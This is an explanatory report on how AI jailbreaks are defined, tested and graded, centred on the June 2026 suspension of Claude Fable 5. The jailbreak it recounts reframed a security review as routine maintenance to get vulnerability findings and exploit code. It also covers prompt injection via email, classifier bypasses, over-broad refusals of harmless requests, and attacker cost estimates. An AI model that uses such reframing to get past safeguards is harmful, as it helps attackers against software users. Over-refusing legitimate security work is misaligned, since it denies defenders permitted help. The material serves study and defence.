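# Grading AI Jailbreaks and Choosing Deployment Restrictions

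## What a jailbreak is and how developers can respond

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model so that it helps with something its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as writing ransomware or building a chemical weapon. They include training the model to refuse, filtering its answers and checking who gets an account. Some people who find jailbreaks are researchers who report them, and some want help with the harmful tasks. Once a jailbreak comes to light, the developer (the company that trains the model and offers it to users) and sometimes a government have to decide how serious it is and how to respond. Responses range from a filter update that most users never notice to taking the model away from everyone, as the US company Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a government order.

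### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaked prompts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the person using the model, who needs only the ability to send it messages. Someone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned, can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, but that is a different attack because it doesn't rely on prompts.

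People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer, distinguishes them in definitions that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters of the model itself. Prompt injection targets an application built on the model, and it works because the application joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted instructions. For example, a stranger might send an email with hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox. An assistant that reads the user's email might follow them, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The user is the victim in this case but the attacker in a jailbreak. Restricting a model to trusted users therefore gives some protection against jailbreaks but very little against this kind of injection, since trusted users get email from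 strangers too.

In practice, the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap. NIST also recognises "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides an application's instructions, and a jailbreak can take that form. Pillar Security, a security vendor, points out that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks in language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. The label on a report is therefore a poor guide, and it is better to look at who is attacking whom.

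A leaked system prompt is less serious. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer or application builder places before the conversation, and users regularly coax models into repeating it. A leak can hurt a business if the text is a trade secret, but it does not by itself unblock any dangerous ability. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic puts such leaks out of scope and notes that it publishes its own system prompts anyway.

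### The layers a jailbreak has to pass

Developers try to leave some dangerous knowledge out of their models. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that this approach has limits because the same biology that helps with vaccines could help somebody modify a pathogen, and because a model can piece together a harmful answer from harmless parts. Developers therefore rely on safeguards around a model that does have the knowledge. They stack several because each one sometimes fails, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

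The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline and on human ratings of its answers. NIST gives two general reasons why this training fails. The model can understand many more kinds of input than its safety training covered, and its training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse.

The next safeguard is a set of safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they score as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice, and an older, less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A jailbreak has to get past both the classifiers and the model's own training, and a prompt that defeats one may not defeat the other.

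Monitoring means that staff and automated systems review past usage for patterns of misuse, which requires keeping conversations for a while. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (June 12, 2026) says this change "carries real costs" with customers. The company wanted the data to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks quickly.

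Account and access rules, such as identity checks, access tiers and staged releases, limit who can attempt a jailbreak. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Restricting access in this way provides much of the protection that classifiers provide when a model is open to the general public.

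A researcher who gets one harmful answer out of a model has beaten the training and the classifiers, but that single demonstration cannot show whether monitoring would have caught a real attacker on the tenth such answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes testing safeguards individually, to find the weak component, and together, to come closer to what an attacker would face.

### The safety margin

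Cybersecurity is hard for classifiers because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes. The examples below are simplified from its lists.

| Class of request | Example | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network as part of an authorised test | Block, until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
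| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services an organisation exposes to the internet | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging code, installing security patches | Allow; a block is probably an error |

In the third row, an administrator at a small firm asks the model to help list which of the firm's own servers can be reached from the internet. This is routine work, but an intruder might start the same way, and the wording of the request doesn't show who is asking. Most people who ask are harmless. But if the developer sets the classifier to allow all such requests, it will also allow some similar ones that lead to harm. So the developer sets it to block many of them, and the administrator gets a refusal that seems to make no sense. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

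Developers choose how wide to make the margin and can revise it later. Anthropic made Fable 5's cyber margin wider than in any earlier launch, and many users complained that the safeguards were too broad. The classifier it added after the June report flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often. Anthropic later narrowed the margin in biology, and reported that the updated classifier triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch. A safety measure that counts only refusals misses these false alarms, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly. In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index that, according to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

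### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Because of the margin, a jailbreak can succeed without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor when the user gets past the classifier but reaches only material the developer was blocking out of caution. If our administrator rewords the request about the firm's servers and gets an answer, that is a minor jailbreak, since the safeguard failed but nobody was harmed.

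A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. For example, a certain phrasing might get the model to write working attack code for one type of software flaw but fail for everything else. Anthropic considers these jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do. However, its July draft for grading jailbreaks allows for a single output serious enough to require a response by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in very widely used software.

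A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. An attacker could use it to get help breaking into a network, stealing the data and writing the ransomware, changing only the request each time. Real attacks usually take several steps, so a technique that covers all of them is far more useful to an attacker than one that covers a single step. Anthropic said at the end of June 2026 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, after testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards before launch. It also said that someone would probably find one eventually.

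"Universal" here refers to tasks, not models. NIST uses "transferable" for an attack that also works on models other than the one it was found on. Neither property implies the other, so a universal jailbreak may work on only one model. Methods for counting tasks and models come later.

A weakness of this scheme is that the developer decides where the margin ends and real harm begins, which determines whether a jailbreak counts as minor. A government or an outside researcher may put that boundary somewhere else. The boundary also moves, because Anthropic treats finding a software vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models can find it too, and as high-risk if they cannot. The same answer from the same model could therefore go from high-risk to low-risk within months as competitors catch up.

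### Why nobody expects perfect resistance

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A developer has an interest in saying so, particularly during a dispute over a jailbreak of its own model, but outside evidence supports the claim. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that the institute's testers had jailbroken every frontier model they tried.

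The time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Protection also varied by type of request. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, against ten minutes for other harmful content, because developers had concentrated on the most dangerous requests. This is why, as *State of Jailbreaks* notes, a model can look very robust in the developer's own documentation while people post embarrassing outputs on social media soon after release. The documentation can still be accurate. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models, so a more capable model is not necessarily better defended. Davies credits engineering investment for stronger resistance.

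More recent tests of newer models had similar results. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, but that the testers did not break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 with the effort they spent. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could do.

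Low failure rates can also mislead, because an attacker who is free to keep trying may eventually succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance per attempt. An attacker would then have a 50% chance of succeeding after about 50 attempts on the first model and about 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer with decent monitoring may close the account long before the fiftieth.

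*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) observes that developers can usually fix a particular jailbreak once they hear of it. They cannot, however, eliminate the supply of new ones. A programmer can often correct a software bug by changing the faulty lines, but a jailbreak exposes only one route through an enormous space of possible wordings, and blocking it leaves the others open. Tightening the classifier until nothing suspicious gets through would also block much of the harmless work.

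The existence of a jailbreak is therefore not enough to justify restricting a model. If it were, every model that Davies tested would have to be withdrawn. Anthropic made this argument against the June order, saying that such a standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Someone could accept the premise and conclude instead that nobody should release models this capable until somebody knows how to secure them. That position is coherent, but it is about releases in general and doesn't help a person who has to decide the same day how to respond to a particular report.

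### The possible responses

That person has roughly five options, and can combine them:

- Repair: the developer trains a safeguard to block the reported technique, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with a classifier that stops it in over 99% of cases.
- Tighter filters: the developer widens the safety margin, so that a whole area of requests becomes harder to reach and more harmless users get refusals.
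- Gating: the developer allows the model, or one capability of it, only to vetted users.
- Geofencing: the developer allows or refuses access according to where the user is, which differs from a rule based on the user's nationality.
- Withdrawal: the developer takes the released model out of service for all users.

A minor jailbreak hardly justifies withdrawing a model, but a note in the next update is not enough if criminals are already using a universal one. Most findings fall somewhere between. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Even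 with a rating, developers must still decide which findings justify which response.

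## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, when no such rating system existed, Anthropic and the US government had about a day to decide what to do about one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. They disagreed about how serious it was. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### The release and the Amazon report

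Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners the same day. Some officials already distrusted how the company handled access to these models. Anthropic had introduced the first Mythos model in April and kept it from the public because it could find unknown software flaws and chain them into complete attacks by itself. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, 12 US technology and financial firms used it to patch their own software before attackers found the same flaws.

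Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for the programme, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. By the time Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

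US officials took part in testing Fable 5 before launch. They did not object to its release, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute got past the launch version's safeguards within a few hours, using a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two days, the institute could get the model, working as an agent, to take several malicious steps in a row, but not to finish a long attack. The institute cautioned that its testing window was short and that these times did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

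Amazon's researchers had their own jailbreak within two days of the launch. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, has declined to discuss the researchers' report. The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who read the report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. Her company, Luta Security, published her account as *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly listed vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but did the work when the researchers presented it as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

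Anthropic later summarised the result similarly, saying that the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Neither account gives the number of vulnerabilities or how often the technique worked. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris says that the paper discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code. So the paper showed that Fable 5's safeguards could miss requests Anthropic wanted them to block, but not that the technique could uncover flaws unknown to defenders.

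### How the report led to an order

Accounts differ on how the White House became involved. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on June 11 during a call with officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. But in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning, but it does not name them or say what they had found.

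On Friday, June 12, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. One official told Politico that the administration had begged the company for hours to work with it. Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026).

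People close to Anthropic instead describe an ultimatum. They say the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one of these people denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the issue. Both sides agree that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow and that the officials did not accept this.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Export-control experts questioned whether the department's powers cover models that people use remotely. Blocking access by location alone would not have satisfied the order, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m.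 it had switched off both models for everyone, but its older models stayed available.

### What officials feared

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter did name a general danger, which was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Officials told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", but they did not say what the agency had concluded.

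Another reported motive was a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti, who reported it, could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards gives little reason to restrict a model that has fewer safeguards and goes only to vetted partners. Concern about who those partners were, or who else had gained access, would be a stronger reason.

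In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The report of the hearing includes no findings from the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell how much the jailbreak influenced it.

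The officials' position is easier to understand given that Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos, the model behind the safeguards, was too dangerous for general release. According to Politico, officials who had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb were baffled that he would not take the model down over a known vulnerability. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, even a bypass that produces ordinary results is a warning, because the next one might expose a capability that only Mythos has.

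### Anthropic's tests on weaker models

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had produced. The company tried the tasks from the Amazon report on less capable models and published the results on June 30.

| Task in the Amazon report | Weaker models that could also do it, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Identify the same vulnerabilities | Many, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
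| Produce the same exploit demonstration | Every model tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

The GPT models come from OpenAI, and Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that a US export order does not reach. If the results are right, an attacker who wanted these outputs could have gotten them from other models. Anthropic had already said on June 12 that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without a bypass. It concluded that the technique had reached only the safety margin and had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

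More than 80 security professionals sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the number of signatories soon reached about 100. The letter, which Kahn (2026) quotes in Fortune, says that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Moussouris, who signed it, noted that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. The signatories use other models for security work, so their letter is good evidence of what those models can do, but not of what the researchers found.

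Ma (2026) reports in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that Moussouris used those words to her followers on X. She argues that defenders need a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that the prompts worked because they asked for exactly that. It was still a jailbreak by NIST's definition, since the researchers were trying to get around a restriction and succeeded, so her objection is really to the restriction. She knows the field well and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her to read the report, and no reviewer chosen by the government has published an account of it.

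Anthropic also ran the weaker-model tests itself and did not publish the prompts or the number of attempts. More importantly, the tests covered only the tasks that Amazon's researchers had chosen, which involved known or planted flaws. Weaker models can match Fable 5 on those tasks even if the same technique would let Fable 5 do something they cannot, such as find a new flaw in widely used software. The Amazon paper, as Moussouris describes it, did not test that either. The officials were worried about something close to this, and neither set of results could reassure them.

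### The repair and the return of the models

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On Monday, June 15, they met officials from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, Commerce was willing to restore Fable 5 if the company resolved the jailbreak concerns, but it and Anthropic still disagreed on whether those concerns were valid. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, though the two sides stayed in contact.

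Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use it, and more than 100 US institutions became eligible for access. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* points out that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the less protected version, but the government could check a list of named institutions, whereas it had to rely on the classifiers for a public model.

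Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, a figure that applies only to that technique. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The repair caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but her second prediction was at least partly right.

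It is less clear how much the repair hindered attackers. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If the danger was that people would use those outputs to cause harm, sending the requests to Opus 4.8 would not remove it. The repair makes more sense as a way to keep people from probing the stronger model through a now widely known opening.

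CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and it comes with no test method or numbers. The finding also covers the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed. As Anthropic had argued from the beginning, a set of safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap.

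The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Announcing the decision, Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter to Anthropic also set conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the company agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and to report any malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

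Anthropic published a fuller list of commitments the same day. For models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with company staff to help them test. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them independently. It committed staff and computing power to joint security research, and said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Most of these commitments concern future releases, and only the classifier dealt directly with the Amazon jailbreak.

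### What nobody could settle without a scale

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, Sacks called it serious, and Moussouris said it was not a jailbreak. They disagreed partly about the facts, but they also had no agreed way to judge severity from them. Even if everyone had accepted that GPT-5.5 produced the same exploit code, they could still have disagreed about whether that made the finding minor, or whether the abilities of the model behind the safeguards should also count. There was also no rule for how many tasks a technique had to work on before it no longer counted as narrow.

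The same problem makes it hard to compare the Amazon jailbreak with the one that the UK's AI Security Institute found before it. According to public descriptions, the institute's jailbreak went further, since it got Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row. Yet Anthropic released the model knowing that result, and the Amazon report led to its withdrawal three days later. There may have been good reasons to treat the two differently. The institute was an invited tester working before release, and officials may have had information about Amazon's findings that they did not share. But without a common scale for grading the two jailbreaks, nobody could check whether the different treatment was justified.

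According to a Politico report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the negotiators were discussing a joint framework by June 18 for judging when future jailbreaks posed a serious danger. Anthropic published its draft CJS scale in July, after the models were available again. The order had ended with a repair and a list of commitments, and neither side had to change its view of how severe the jailbreak had been.

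## Testing whether a jailbreak is repeatable, and by whom

A screenshot of a harmful answer shows that a jailbreak worked once. To judge how serious it is, a developer also needs to know how often it works, which safeguards it gets past, and how much money and skill it takes. The public accounts of the Amazon report leave most of this out.

### Repeating the attack

The tester starts by recording the name of the model the report is about, the date, and the settings. The date matters because developers keep changing models after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that its scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the scores published at launch. One important setting is the reasoning level, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's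 leaderboard, explains that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher levels because they have more room to notice that something is wrong.

The tester then runs the technique many times, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, warns that an attack can have a high average success rate and still fail to reproduce consistently.

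A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of a jailbreak's success rate. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 74%. Timm and colleagues calculate that a tester needs 103 runs to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, if the tester accepts a 5% risk of passing the weaker technique and a 20% risk of failing the stronger one.

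Sending the same harmful requests without a jailbreak is also useful, because otherwise a tester could credit the jailbreak with answers the model would have given anyway. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times this way, to imitate somebody who simply keeps asking. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of 180 technical requests at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

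### Grading the answers

Somebody has to decide whether each answer really helps with the harmful task. In a technical field this should be a domain expert, since a wrong recipe can look as convincing as a right one. Experts are slow and expensive, so large studies use an automatic judge, another AI model that scores the answers. Xu and colleagues give the judge the original harmful request and leave out the jailbreak prompt, which may disguise the request too heavily for the judge to identify it.

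The opening words of an answer are a poor guide to whether a jailbreak worked. FAR.AI told its human graders to count an answer as a success if it gave usable instructions, even after an apology, and to reject one that gave nothing harmful, even if it began with "Sure". Its automatic judge scored each answer for compliance, relevance, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success.

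Timm and colleagues checked this judge against 600 answers that people had graded, and it matched the human grades on 89.0% of them. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. It missed a third of the jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity.

Missed successes make strong techniques look weaker. If a technique works on 90% of requests and the judge misses 23.6% of the successes, the measured rate is about 69%. False alarms matter more when successes are rare. Suppose a technique works in 0.5% of 10,000 attempts. The judge would catch about 38 of the 50 real successes and flag about 230 harmless answers, so only about one in seven flagged answers would be a real success.

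In FAR.AI's audit of 100 answers from GPT-5.5, the judge flagged two, and both were false alarms. Human graders initially marked five other answers as jailbroken, but a second, blind review reversed all five. When successful jailbreaks are rare, people should therefore check each reported one by hand, preferably without knowing the first verdict.

FAR.AI's graders were experts in attacking AI models, not in chemistry or biology, and the study did not test whether the answers were accurate. It counted an answer as a "success" if it was specific enough for an expert to check. This does not measure how much the answer would help an attacker.

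### Which layer gave way

The tester also has to find out which safeguard the technique got past. Soon after Fable 5 came out, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model had been "liberated". Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly the model's system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), also treated the model's restriction on cyberattacks as broken.

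Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that Pliny had gotten the model past its conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the worst misuse run separately, so bypassing the refusals does not switch them off. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not written some of the posted answers, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

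A tester who overlooks the notice that a request was blocked can easily mistake an answer from the stand-in, Opus 4.8, for one from Fable 5. Anthropic did not say whether this had happened to Pliny. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that the company has not confirmed the leaked system prompt either.

In FAR.AI's July tests, Timm and colleagues counted how often each service rejected plain harmful requests before the model wrote anything. Fable 5's service rejected all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service rejected none of the cyber requests, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. A technique that only stops the model from refusing would therefore be enough to get Gemini's answer to a cyber request, but with Fable 5 the request would also have to get past a classifier.

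Anthropic's argument is plausible, but the company is assessing a claim against its own product. Its definition of a true jailbreak is also narrower than NIST's, since it requires both a bypass of the core safeguards and meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Pliny's screenshots don't help much, because they show selected successes without the number of failures. Settling the matter would require rerunning the prompts on a fixed version and recording each time whether a classifier intervened and which model answered. Anthropic has the logs for this, but an outsider can see only part of the information, such as whether a refusal came from the service or from the model.

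The dispute became more confusing after the suspension. 0DIN, which tests models against catalogues of known attacks, called Pliny's jailbreak the proximate cause of the government order. Officials and Anthropic instead discussed Amazon's finding, which concerned a different technique.

Published scores can also measure different layers of protection. OpenAI ran the jailbreak test in its GPT-5.6 system card on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any classifiers. This fairly reflects what an attacker would face with each model, but it does not compare the models' own training. In a later post, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The 59% figure seems very low for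 a model on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI and FAR.AI used different attacks, but the classifiers probably explain part of the difference between their results.

### Success over many attempts

Once testers have a success rate *p*, they can estimate an attacker's chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts with the same formula as before, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 10% over ten attempts, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500.

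Gray Swan's latest single-attempt rates, measured across a mixture of attacks, are all above 1%. The last column gives the formula's results for the biological figures.

| Model | Chemical weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, one attempt | Biological weapons, 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 72% |

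Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. An average rate of 1% might mean that every prompt works one time in a hundred, or that one prompt in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a failed prompt is pointless. A skilled attacker does better than the formula predicts, because they learn something from each refusal about what to change.

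The chance of a successful jailbreak varied widely in Gray Swan's public contest in November. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. If every message had the same chance, somebody who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The average participant sent more than 1,200, but only 1,179 participants ever succeeded. Some people probably gave up after a few tries. Skill and the choice of target must have mattered too, since the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

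Defenders also respond to failed attempts. OpenAI's automated systems look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker may therefore face a stricter model on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

Account bans change the calculation more drastically. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*), and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned (*b*). The chance of succeeding before a ban is then *p* / (*p* + *b*(1 − *p*)), or about 17%, compared with 63% for 100 unrestricted attempts. But an attacker with ten accounts would still have an 84% chance of at least one success if the developer cannot link them. Bans therefore work best when new accounts are hard to get.

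### When every attempt fails

A jailbreak that fails every trial in a test may still have a success rate above zero. A technique with a true rate of 1% would fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 300 failures rule out a rate of 1% with only about 95% confidence. In general, if all *n* independent trials fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

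If all *n* independent attempts at a jailbreak fail, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3/*n*, so a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to claim a rate below 0.1%. If the judge misses a quarter of real successes, the limit rises to about 4/*n*. The result applies only to the kind of attack tested, and a different technique might work on the first try.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

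FAR.AI needed this rule for its July 2026 study because no attack succeeded against two of the four leading models it compared. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks AI systems to test them) assembled the other 500.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each attack was first tested on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tested on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tested on the full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as universal in that domain.

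| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost is the total spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who needs only one, and who tries each candidate on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. They multiplied the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per candidate and the number of candidates the attacker would have to try. They then corrected for near-duplicates, because several versions of one trick exploit the same weakness.

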